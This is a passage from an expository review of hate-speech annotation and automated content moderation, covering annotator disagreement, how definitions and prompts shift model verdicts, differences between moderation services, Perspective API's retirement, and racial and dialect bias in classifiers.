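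Crowdworkers often disagreed when labelling HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three of them labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that the crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the posts in the training set. In the test set, 43 per cent of the disputes were only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise this boundary, which matters a great deal to a platform that bans one and allows the other. But in the other 57 per cent of disputes, at least one crowdworker labelled the post normal, so much of the disagreement was about whether anything was wrong with the post at all.

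They then trained a BERT classifier on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 69 per cent of posts overall, with 80 per cent accuracy where annotators had been unanimous and 58 per cent where they had not. Some of that gap is probably unavoidable. If 40 per cent of people find a post hateful, two separate panels of three would reach the same majority verdict only about 54 per cent of the time, so a model has no stable answer to learn.

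### What predicts an annotator's labels

Carelessness alone would not make annotators' labels depend on their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then asked about their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swearing. One read, "Where is white history month?"

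The best predictor of the ratings was an annotator's score on a scale of racist beliefs, which covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. People who scored higher saw less racism in the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. The correlation was −0.47 for believing that offensive speech should be free and −0.44 for being conservative. Annotators' race mattered less. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

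Annotators with racist beliefs gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but part of this correlation follows almost automatically from what the posts said. One said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and a person who believes that is unlikely to call the post racist. A second experiment, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post, was more like ordinary dataset work. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but less strongly. Political leaning no longer had a significant effect on those ratings, though conservatives did rate posts in African American English as more racist.

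Newer work makes the political pattern less clear. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), Republicans and conservatives used the hate-speech label more than others did on posts about a US election. The link with ideology was weak (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1), and only 34 crowdworkers supplied the labels, so a few of them could have produced the association. The type of post may also explain the reversal, since Sap and colleagues chose attacks on Black people, whereas election posts may attack groups that conservatives identify with. If so, it is misleading to call conservatives lenient about hate speech in general.

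Evidence about what people want platforms to remove is also mixed. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) argue in *Illusory interparty disagreement* that American partisans agree on which hate speech to censor but do not know it. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed people in ten countries a standardised hateful post and found that both predicted how they wanted it moderated. The two findings are compatible if people on the left and right rank posts in a similar order but differ on how bad a post must be before a platform should act.

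*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) analysed the largest set of labels, about 136,000 from more than 8,000 annotators, for differences by age, religion and other traits. It compared how people with and without a given trait labelled posts attacking a given group. The difference was statistically significant in 900 of the 1,950 combinations of trait and targeted group. Teenagers and young adults tended to see less hate than others, and older and religious people more. Annotators were also slightly more likely to see hate in attacks on their own group, though not consistently.

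Most of these differences were small, though with so many labels even a small difference can be statistically significant. A few were large. When men and other annotators differed over posts attacking gay people, men gave the harsher label about 87 per cent of the time. Giorgi and colleagues call such differences biases, but they had no correct labels to check against, so they cannot tell whether older annotators label too much as hate speech or younger ones too little.

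The evidence on personality is much weaker. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) reported that traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness affected how 170 people answered a questionnaire about hate speech. But each person judged only two posts, one of them harmless, and the statistical test showed that patterns of answers differed, not who would call more posts hateful. The study's result on age is based on only 27 people outside the youngest group.

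Raters' nationality also seems to matter. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment by Joni Salminen and others in which nationality significantly affected how hateful crowdworkers from 50 countries found the same comments.

In 2016 Zeerak Talat, then publishing as Waseem, compared hate-speech labels from crowdworkers with labels from feminist activists, whom the study treated as experts. The crowdworkers labelled more posts as hate speech, and models trained on the activists' labels performed better. Zhang and colleagues add that the crowdworkers labelled the extra posts "wrongly", but that follows only if the activists' judgement is the standard, and activists have their own views about where sexism begins. The study is evidence against the suspicion that people who campaign against hate speech label posts as hateful more readily than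 others do.

### Noise or real disagreement?

Engineers have traditionally treated disagreement among annotators as noise. On this view, annotators disagree because they get tired, misread posts or misunderstand the task, and the solution is better training, clearer rules and more votes per post. Others argue that people hold different opinions about what is hateful, and that a single label erases some of them. Sang and Stanton, who take this view, argue that when training raises agreement, it also removes meaningful differences in how people interpret speech.

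Zhang and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by giving annotators more context, time and expertise, and seeing which disagreements disappear. For example, an annotator who skims the woman's post about hearing a man on a train call Muslims cockroaches may notice only the insult, and would probably change the label after reading it again. But two people can read "Immigrants should all be sent home" carefully, understand it in the same way and still disagree about whether it is hateful.

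HateXplain's annotators also marked the words that led them to their label, which allows a partial test of why they disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at pairs who had split between "hate speech" and "offensive" on the same post. In 58 per cent of the pairs, the words both people marked made up at least half of all the words either marked. This makes it unlikely that they were usually reacting to different parts of the post, and fits the idea that they drew the line between the two labels in different places. The researchers acknowledge that this does not rule out carelessness, since one of the three annotators may have chosen the wrong label.

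Statistical methods can separate carelessness from real disagreement between social groups if researchers know something about the annotators. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built one called *NUTMEG*. It assumes that each group has its own correct label for a post and that members give that label unless they are being careless. It therefore estimates annotators' reliability from how often they agree with their own group, rather than with the majority. In simulated data, these estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes one right answer for everybody.

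The weak point of *NUTMEG* is its assumption that attentive members of a group all agree, which would lead it to treat a thoughtful dissenter as careless. Members often disagree, for example about reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use to express pride or closeness. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) stresses the variety of attitudes toward these slurs within communities.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos reanalysed four datasets, two of them made up of conversations with chatbots, to see how much disagreement such groups can explain. They looked for items on which ratings fell into separate camps. Race helped explain the camps in three of the datasets, but not in the data from Sap and colleagues. In the two datasets with only five or six annotators per post, some posts remained split however the researchers divided the annotators. They suspect this is because so few people rated each post, and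 they estimate that up to 20 annotators per post would give a reasonably reliable answer. Many datasets have three to five, which is too few to show whether a lone dissenter represents a group or made a mistake.

### Do clearer rules help?

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested whether showing people a definition improves agreement. They asked 56 people to judge 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. Of these, 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the rest saw no definition. Agreement was very low in both groups, with alphas between 0.18 and 0.29 depending on the question, and the definition did not consistently improve it. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is harmless. The researchers had reached only 0.38 when they labelled a larger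 set of tweets.

The definition did make people want more tweets banned. Those who saw it wanted to ban 33 per cent of the tweets, compared with 18 per cent among the others. When asked whether a tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, each of them nearly always gave the same answer to both questions. They seem to have accepted that hate speech should be banned without agreeing on which tweets were hate speech. The two groups still ranked the tweets similarly. The percentage of people who called each tweet hate speech had a correlation of 0.90 between the groups. An average over many people can therefore be fairly stable even when individual labels are not.

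Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argued that dataset creators should first decide what they want from annotators. Their *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which people give their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply someone else's rule. To show the difference, the researchers gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people in Britain. They chose tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

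| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do you personally feel this is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet a two-part definition of hate speech? | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria in detailed guidelines? | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or people for belonging to one. It produced no more agreement than asking people for their opinions, which fits what Ross and colleagues found. People given so little guidance seem to fall back on their own views. The detailed guidelines produced far more agreement, even on tweets that had already divided people.

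How to interpret disagreement between annotators depends on what they were asked. If a researcher wants to know what people find hateful, minority opinions are part of the answer, and training annotators to agree would hide them. If a platform wants to enforce a rule, an annotator who dislikes a permitted slogan should still label it as permitted. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. Many datasets mix the two approaches. Their creators gave annotators a brief definition that left room for opinion and then took a majority vote, so the labels are neither a good survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

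Sang and Stanton's objection is much weaker against a platform that openly enforces its own policy, because moderators can apply a policy without sharing its values. But the experiment shows only that people can learn to apply the same rule, not that the rule is good. Two companies could write opposite guidelines on immigration, and the annotators at each company could still agree with one another at a kappa near 0.8. The disagreement would then be among the people who write the guidelines instead of among the annotators.

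Prescriptive guidelines can be an improvement on majority votes if outsiders can read them. Röttger and colleagues count this as an advantage of the prescriptive approach, because people can challenge a belief once someone has written it down. A majority vote provides no written belief to challenge. But the detailed rules may not be public. Röttger and colleagues mention some 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that became known in 2021 only because a whistleblower shared them.

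Detailed rules do not remove all disagreement either. Sang and Stanton cite a study in which two moderators labelled the same comments with a kappa of 0.46, about the same as for A and B in the example above. The Oversight Board also split over "gang rape specialists".

### Agreement on extreme cases

The figures so far understate how much people agree about ordinary posts, most of which nearly everyone would call harmless. Röttger and colleagues chose disputed tweets, and Ross and colleagues searched for tweets with hostile hashtags. Wang and colleagues found that the creators of 73 of the 135 datasets selected posts by keyword, which brings in many posts that contain a suspicious word but may not be hateful.

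People tend to agree about the worst posts. Röttger and colleagues cite work by Salminen and others in which crowdworkers agreed more at the two ends of a hate scale than in the middle. They also point out that annotators given hardly any instructions can agree very closely on datasets that contain only clear cases. They mention a study of eight countries in which opinions about sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful.

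This weakens the strongest version of the critics' second premise. A platform that removed only explicit calls for violence against a group would rarely have to overrule a large minority of its annotators. But the critics' argument requires only that a substantial share of the posts platforms act on are disputed, and none of these studies measured that share. The rate in HateXplain, almost half, is not a good estimate for the posts a platform removes, because the dataset's creators did not select posts based on whether a platform had removed them.

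Platforms could limit automatic removal to clear cases if software gave high scores only to posts that people agree about. The evidence that it does is mixed. When the HateXplain classifier wrongly labelled a post on which annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", its confidence averaged 0.71. A strict threshold would exclude many of these errors, though the average doesn't show how many had much higher confidence. But in the multilingual tests of tweets described earlier, even the highest scores often went to posts that were merely offensive.

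Agreement about extreme cases also gives platforms little help with the posts in between. A company can use it to justify removing a call to burn down a mosque, but not to decide what to do with "Immigrants should all be sent home". To treat such posts consistently, the company has to decide whether they count as hate speech and train its annotators to apply that decision, even though many annotators and users would disagree with it.

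## Do different models and definitions give different verdicts?

If every competent model applied a company's rule the same way, the choice of model would hardly matter, and critics could direct all their objections at the rule. To test whether verdicts depend on the definition or the model, researchers have changed the definition while keeping the model and posts the same, and have given the same posts to different models.

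### Changing the definition

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 definitions into 14 elements. Thirteen of the definitions come from research papers, three from platform policies, two from official documents and two from chatbots. Four elements appear in nearly every definition: a form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link between the hostility and some characteristic of the group. Without the fourth, the definition covers offensive language in general. The other ten are optional and include a list of characteristics, a mention of likely consequences, an exception for attacks on someone's opinions or personality, and a warning that hate can be implicit.

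The researchers then recombined the elements into new definitions and put them into prompts for three fairly small language models. Each model labelled 3,901 texts from each of three datasets as hate speech or not. The first dataset, HateCheck, contained short sentences that researchers wrote to test for particular weaknesses in hate-speech detectors. The second contained texts that people wrote to fool a classifier, and the third contained real comments from social media.

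They scored the models by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The invented classifier in the first section, with a precision of 67 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent, has an F1 of 73 per cent. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless ones. The scores on HateCheck were as follows.

| Model | No definition | Best definition | Worst definition |
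| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 | 84.8 | 80.1 | 76.0 |
| Mistral | 78.6 | 81.7 | 73.9 |
| Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 74.4 |

Every definition made Llama-3 worse and Flan-T5 better, while some helped Mistral and others hurt it. Adding a list of characteristics, the likely consequences and a warning about implicit hate to the definition gave Mistral its best score and Llama-3 its worst. Llama-3's training data may have included HateCheck, which would inflate its score without a definition, but it also did better without one on the real comments.

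Adding a definition also changed the two models' errors in different ways. Llama-3 missed fewer hateful texts but flagged more harmless ones, whereas Mistral flagged fewer harmless ones. A company that kept its policy but switched from one model to the other could therefore make its moderation stricter or more lenient without meaning to.

These models were small and are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) presents HATEDECIDE, an evaluation on four datasets. It concentrates on structured decision models, which take a text, a question and a fixed set of answers, then return one answer with a score. The evaluation compared seven models' verdicts with and without each dataset's own definition, making 28 comparisons. The definition significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in eight comparisons and significantly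 reduced it in another eight, while the other 12 were inconclusive. Even CoPE, which was trained to apply written policies, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when it had the definition.

Much of the effect was not visible in the overall scores, just as when Palla and colleagues reworded a policy. Adding a definition changed between 2.8 and 28 per cent of the verdicts across the six structured decision models. For one small model, it changed nearly a fifth of the verdicts on one dataset, but macro-F1 moved by less than one point because the corrections and new mistakes almost cancelled out.

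Paschalides and colleagues warn against reading these results as proof that models ignore definitions. They measured agreement with existing labels, and the annotators may not have followed the definition either. One dataset's definition, for example, excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. If an annotator forgot this exclusion and a model applied it, the benchmark would count the model as wrong. For HateXplain, the researchers borrowed a definition from an earlier dataset because they could not confirm which one HateXplain's creators had used. The experiment therefore shows that definitions change many verdicts, but not how faithfully models apply them. To measure that, researchers would need to label the same texts separately under several definitions.

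Classifiers that learn from labels do even worse when the definition and the data change together. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had a macro-F1 of at least 0.80 when tested on the same dataset it was trained on. When Paschalides and colleagues trained it on the social-media comments and tested it on HateCheck, it scored 0.27. Some of that drop comes from differences in writing style and sampling rather than from the change in definition.

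### Asking smaller questions

If models interpret "is this hate speech?" differently, more specific questions might help. In *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text, including whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises people, advocates excluding them, or incites violence. Another question is whether the writer endorses the hostile message or is only quoting it. The model answers each question separately, and no prompt asks for a verdict. A decision tree, a short chain of if-then rules learned from labelled posts, then combines the ten answers into a verdict.

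"Immigrants should all be sent home" would probably get a "yes" for exclusion and a "no" for slurs and violence. The answer about a protected group would depend on whether the model counted immigrants as one. The tree would then determine whether exclusion alone was enough to label the sentence hate speech, and a tree trained on another dataset might give a different result. The method shows more exactly where the dispute is but does not settle it.

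Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with a direct question on eight language models and five datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The checklist did better in 37 of the 40 comparisons, sometimes by a lot. On HateXplain, for example, it raised the AUC of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 0.625 to 0.802. But the comparison favours the checklist, because its prompts included worked examples and its decision tree was trained on labelled data, while the direct question used neither.

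HATEDECIDE tests the same idea more strictly. The direct question and the smaller questions came with the same definition, and the researchers themselves wrote the rules for combining the answers. Splitting the question significantly improved results in six of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. Neither of the two commercial language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, improved significantly. Splitting can fail because one mistaken answer can block a correct verdict. A model called Laya found 55 per cent of the hateful texts in one dataset when asked directly, but only 28 per cent when asked smaller questions, mostly because it labelled hateful texts as unintentional.

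Asking a model smaller questions makes its mistakes easier to investigate. In one test, this removed 1,255 false positives from the results of a small model that had labelled almost every comment hateful. In 96 per cent of those cases, the model's answers identified abuse but no attack on anyone's identity, which gives a human reviewer much more to check than a bare "not hate" label.

### Changing the model

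Moderation models also differ in how their built-in categories define hate speech. Chance and Chang observe that ShieldGemma's hate-speech category mentions racial slurs, while the corresponding category in WildGuard, a model from the research institute AllenAI, has no definition.

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences to seven systems. Two were dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four were general language models, and one was Perspective API. The researchers built the sentences from templates such as "All [group] are a plague on society", filling in 125 groups and sometimes adding a call for violence. They also made positive and neutral sentences about the same groups.

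Average scores for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The gaps between systems were much wider for some groups than for others. Attacks on "woke people", for example, averaged 0.94 on Mistral's service and 0.42 on OpenAI's.

These numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement over what to remove. A score of 0.6 from one system may not mean the same as 0.6 from another, and Perspective measures toxicity, which Fasching and Lelkes treated as hate speech. The systems also flag sentences at different scores. From the pattern of flags, the researchers inferred a threshold of about 0.63 for Mistral's service and 0.40 for OpenAI's. Mistral Large, one of the general models, gave higher scores than GPT-4o but also tended to need a higher score before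 it flagged a sentence. Comparing only the flags would therefore remove some of the difference.

The positive sentences are clearer evidence because some of the gaps are too wide for thresholds to explain. When a sentence praised white nationalists or members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's service scored it above 0.99, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03 or less. At the thresholds above, Mistral's would flag such praise and OpenAI's would normally let it through. It isn't obvious which is right. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, but one of the definitions in HATEDECIDE treats support for hateful organisations as hate speech. The two services seem to differ on a real question about what counts as hate speech.

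Each language model was, however, very consistent with itself. In a preliminary test, Fasching and Lelkes gave the four general models 1,000 sentences with ten prompts that varied in length, format and definition of hate speech. Agreement within each model had an alpha above 0.9, far higher than human annotators usually reach, but the models still disagreed substantially with one another.

That result seems at odds with HATEDECIDE, where a definition could change more than a quarter of the verdicts. The texts may explain the difference, since a definition is less likely to change the verdict on a sentence that says a whole group should be exterminated than on an ambiguous real comment. Most of the models in HATEDECIDE's definition test were also much smaller. Still, the consistency suggests that choosing a model can matter more than rewording its prompt, at least for crude attacks.

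Artificial sentences leave out sarcasm, coded language and most of what makes real posts hard to judge. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) instead used four existing datasets, two with mostly explicit hate and two with mostly implicit hate. They sent about five million queries to Perspective and to commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All five missed a lot of implicit hate and tended to give too much weight to words that name a group. One of the datasets, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written statements whose hostility is often implicit. Two of the services had almost the same accuracy on it but made very different mistakes.

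| Service | Accuracy | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 62.7% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Perspective | 61.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Google's service caught 64.5 per cent of the hateful statements and Perspective caught 24.6 per cent, a gap of about 40 points. Google's also wrongly flagged more of the harmless statements, by about 38 points. Half of the statements were hateful, so the two services must have given opposite verdicts on at least 39 per cent of them. A forum that used Google's service would have removed far more harmless speech than one that used Perspective, and left up far less hate.

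Thresholds again explain some of this. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it ranked the statements fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. Google's AUC was only 0.65, a weakness that no threshold could fix. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. They ran these tests in 2024, and the services may have changed since.

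### High scores and borderline posts

Even two very accurate systems can disagree often. If each is right about 90 per cent of posts, they disagree on none when they make exactly the same mistakes, and on 20 per cent when they never make the same mistake. Their accuracy alone does not show where in this range their actual rate of disagreement falls. If the benchmark contains mainly clear cases, both systems can score close to 100 per cent and still disagree on many of the posts it leaves out.

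The two commercial models in HATEDECIDE, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, scored almost the same on HateCheck, with macro-F1s of 0.974 and 0.976, but differed more on HateXplain. HateCheck's sentences were written to have definite answers, so the models could nearly tie by recognising the same clear cases. The 1,924 HateXplain posts came from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Luna flagged 94 per cent of the posts labelled hateful, but only 49 per cent of all the posts it flagged had that label. Sol flagged 78 per cent of the posts labelled hateful, and 64 per cent of all the posts it flagged had that label.

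Since 594 of the posts had a "hate" label, Luna must have flagged about 1,140 posts and Sol about 720. They therefore disagreed on at least a fifth of the dataset, although both used the same definition and came from the same company. A platform that replaced Luna with Sol would treat hundreds of these posts differently without changing its written policy, which is the kind of hidden choice described in the critics' third premise.

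Many of the disputed posts probably lie between offensive language and hate speech. When Paschalides and colleagues asked for three categories instead of two, Sol labelled 42 per cent of the merely offensive posts as hate. HateXplain's annotators also had trouble separating the two. Because the benchmark uses majority labels, a model can lose points for a verdict that a third of the annotators shared, so a low score on such posts does not always mean the model is bad. The benchmark also gives little help to platforms, which still have to decide how to classify these posts.

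### Perspective API and the problem of a single measure

One way to avoid conflicting verdicts is for everyone to use the same system, and toxicity detection largely settled on Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It was free, took about a tenth of a second to score a short text, and eventually covered 18 languages. The New York Times and Vox Media used it for their comment sections, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers adopted it too, and as more studies used it, others had more reason to use it so that their results would be comparable.

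Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and that it wants to work on other problems.

A second paper on such tools, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were general critiques. The other 223 break down as follows.

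| Use of Perspective | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Comparison model for hate-speech or toxicity detection | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |

Some of these papers used Perspective's toxicity score to measure things it was not designed for, including hate speech and political incivility, without acknowledging the difference. The survey cites a test on tweets by members of the US Congress, in which no threshold gave Perspective an F1 above 0.33 against human judgements of incivility. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity for Perspective required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. Its annotators could label a comment toxic if it met only one of these conditions, so the labels covered a broader category than the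 public definition.

Jigsaw also retrained the model, sometimes without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them in a toxic way. Perspective originally scored the openings before September 2020, and 21,744 counted as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same openings in February 2023, using the same threshold of 0.5, only 11,676 did.

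The new scores also changed comparisons between language models. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 models partly by how much toxic text they produced, using scores from different dates. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs about six months after HELM's release, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Jigsaw had reasons to retrain Perspective, since slurs change and the old model had known biases. But it gave users no version number to cite, so they could not tell whether a model had become less toxic or Perspective had become more lenient.

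Hartmann and colleagues think the worst damage came from using Perspective at several stages of building a language model. Suppose it wrongly gives high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing a certain expression. A developer uses Perspective to filter the training data, so that expression appears less often in the data for the new model. Other researchers use its scores as labels to train a toxicity classifier, which learns the same mistake. Finally, Perspective is used to evaluate the new model's output, and the model does well partly because it avoids the harmless expression. The original error has improved the model's evaluation, and nobody notices unless they check against independent human labels.

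This loop is plausible, and the survey documents each use, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for it is qualitative, and the survey doesn't measure how much the errors grew. They add that Perspective looks bad partly because Jigsaw published more about its failures than its competitors did about theirs. Perspective did better than academic models in tests on real-world data, though its absolute performance was poor. To keep some record of it, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts. After the shutdown, researchers will be able to compare new tools with those scores but won't be able to use Perspective to score new posts.

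### Does a written prompt make the definition visible?

Supporters of policy-as-prompt can argue that it solves much of this problem. Perspective's definition was spread across 38 million training records, and a user who disliked it could do little but choose another threshold. A prompt, like detailed guidelines for annotators, puts the rule in writing where critics can challenge it, and a company can rewrite it in an afternoon.

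This is an advantage if the company publishes the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues note that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models.

A published prompt could also mislead people, because the model may not apply the definition in the prompt. Neumann and colleagues argue that a policy in a prompt cannot completely control a model's behaviour, and the experiments support this. Two OpenAI models given the same definition flagged very different numbers of posts, and a definition that helped one small model hurt another. Perspective's labels also didn't fully match its public definition. A clear, detailed prompt might make such a mismatch harder to notice, since readers would assume the model was following it.

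It is easier to change a model's prompt than to control the effect. When one of the HATEDECIDE models received a dataset's definition, 21 per cent of its verdicts changed. Judged by the dataset's labels, the definition corrected the verdicts on 7 per cent of the texts and introduced errors on 14 per cent. A company that adds a sentence to its prompt to protect one kind of speech may therefore also change how it moderates other kinds.

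Paschalides and colleagues advise companies to label a sample of posts under their own policy and test a model on those posts before relying on it. A company could repeat the test whenever it edits the prompt, checking how many individual verdicts changed as well as the overall score. It would also need to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, which may happen without warning. OpenAI, for instance, offers its free moderation service under the name "omni-moderation-latest" and can replace the model behind that name while the customer's policy stays the same.

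## How do models come to judge some groups' speech more harshly?

The critics' fourth premise is that a model's mistakes are not spread evenly across groups of users, as random mistakes would be, because models add social bias. A model can be biased against a group's speakers, flagging their harmless posts more often than other people's, or it can protect a group unequally, missing more attacks on that group than on others. A Black user would suffer both if a platform removed her friendly greeting and left up a racist reply. Only bias against speakers silences anyone, but much of the recent evidence is about unequal protection.

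### Words that name a group

A classifier learns which words tend to appear in posts labelled hateful, including words that are not insults. Comments attacking gay people usually contain the word "gay", while harmless comments about football or the weather rarely do. A classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a toxicity classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" because words like "gay" were far more common in the comments labelled toxic than in the rest.

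Later datasets have the same imbalance. In their audit of five commercial moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues selected HateXplain sentences that contained neutral words for minority groups and found that 85 per cent were labelled as hate speech, so a model could get that share right by flagging every one.

To test whether five moderation services relied on words that name groups, researchers compared pairs of sentences that were identical except that one named a minority and the other the corresponding majority. They used about 25,700 pairs built from templates and 9,200 adapted from HateXplain. In harmless sentences, most minority words raised the score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people and appeared in all five services. It was small for women and Black people, and words for Latin Americans often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

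A small difference in score matters only if it carries a post over the threshold, but some errors were extreme. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 machine-written statements about Jewish people, even though 200 of the 400 were harmless. It also flagged many harmless statements about Muslims, but swapping the identity word made little difference for those statements. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that nearby words such as "Islam" caused this. If so, a test that changes only the group's name would miss part of the bias.

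### Choosing the training posts

Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, cite an estimate that harmful posts make up no more than 3 per cent of tweets. A random sample of 10,000 would contain at most 300, so many dataset creators search by keyword instead, which introduces accidental patterns into the data.

One widely used dataset from 2016 began with a search for 17 terms. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports that most of the tweets labelled sexist in it came from arguments about an Australian television show. A classifier trained on this dataset could learn to treat mentions of the show as a sign of sexism. Hartmann and colleagues add that a single author wrote about 90 per cent of the tweets labelled racist, so the classifier could also learn that person's style.

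Searching for posts by keyword can also select for race. Many Black Americans use a form of the n-word among themselves as a friendly term. Davidson and colleagues found it in 2.25 per cent of tweets whose language was typical of Black neighbourhoods and in 0.15 per cent of tweets whose language was typical of white neighbourhoods. A search for that word would therefore pick up tweets from the first group at 15 times the rate of the second, including ordinary conversation that annotators often fail to recognise as such.

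### Annotators who misread a dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, spoken by many Black Americans and some people who are not Black. In it, "I saw his ass yesterday" is a casual way of saying "I saw him yesterday". In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective API scored the first sentence at 95 per cent for toxicity and the second at 6 per cent.

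Sap and colleagues examined two sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, one collected by Thomas Davidson and others in 2017 and the other by Antigoni-Maria Founta and others in 2018. In both, tweets that resembled African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". The researchers then trained a classifier on each set and measured how often it wrongly applied each label to tweets in the two kinds of English.

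| Training data | Wrongly applied label | African American English | White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson (2017) | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson (2017) | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta (2018) | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta (2018) | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The gaps are large for offensiveness and abuse but much smaller for hate speech, where the classifier made more mistakes on white-aligned tweets in the 2017 data. On these figures, a platform that removes only hate speech would harm speakers of the dialect much less than one that removes everything toxic.

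In 2019, Davidson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five datasets, including those two, and ran them on ordinary tweets. Of these, 1.1 million came from users whose language was typical of Black neighbourhoods and 14.5 million from users whose language was typical of white ones. The classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled 4.9 per cent of the first group's tweets as hate speech, and 1.9 per cent of the second's. The classifiers also applied nearly all the other negative labels more often to the first group's tweets.

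Nobody had labelled these tweets by hand, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote rather than classifier error. Davidson and colleagues thought this unlikely for racism, since Black Americans are more often its targets. When they compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, the gaps mostly shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that vocabulary explains much of the bias but not all of it.

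Sap and colleagues also tested whether information about dialect or race would change how annotators rated 1,351 tweets. In 42.5 per cent of ratings of tweets in African American English, annotators without this information judged that the tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1 per cent when annotators saw a note about the dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race.

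This is good evidence that many of the original labels came from misunderstanding, but it does not show that every changed answer was a correction. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have become lenient because they did not want to seem prejudiced. Garg and colleagues warn that information about a speaker's background could instead bring out an annotator's prejudices.

### What language models absorb

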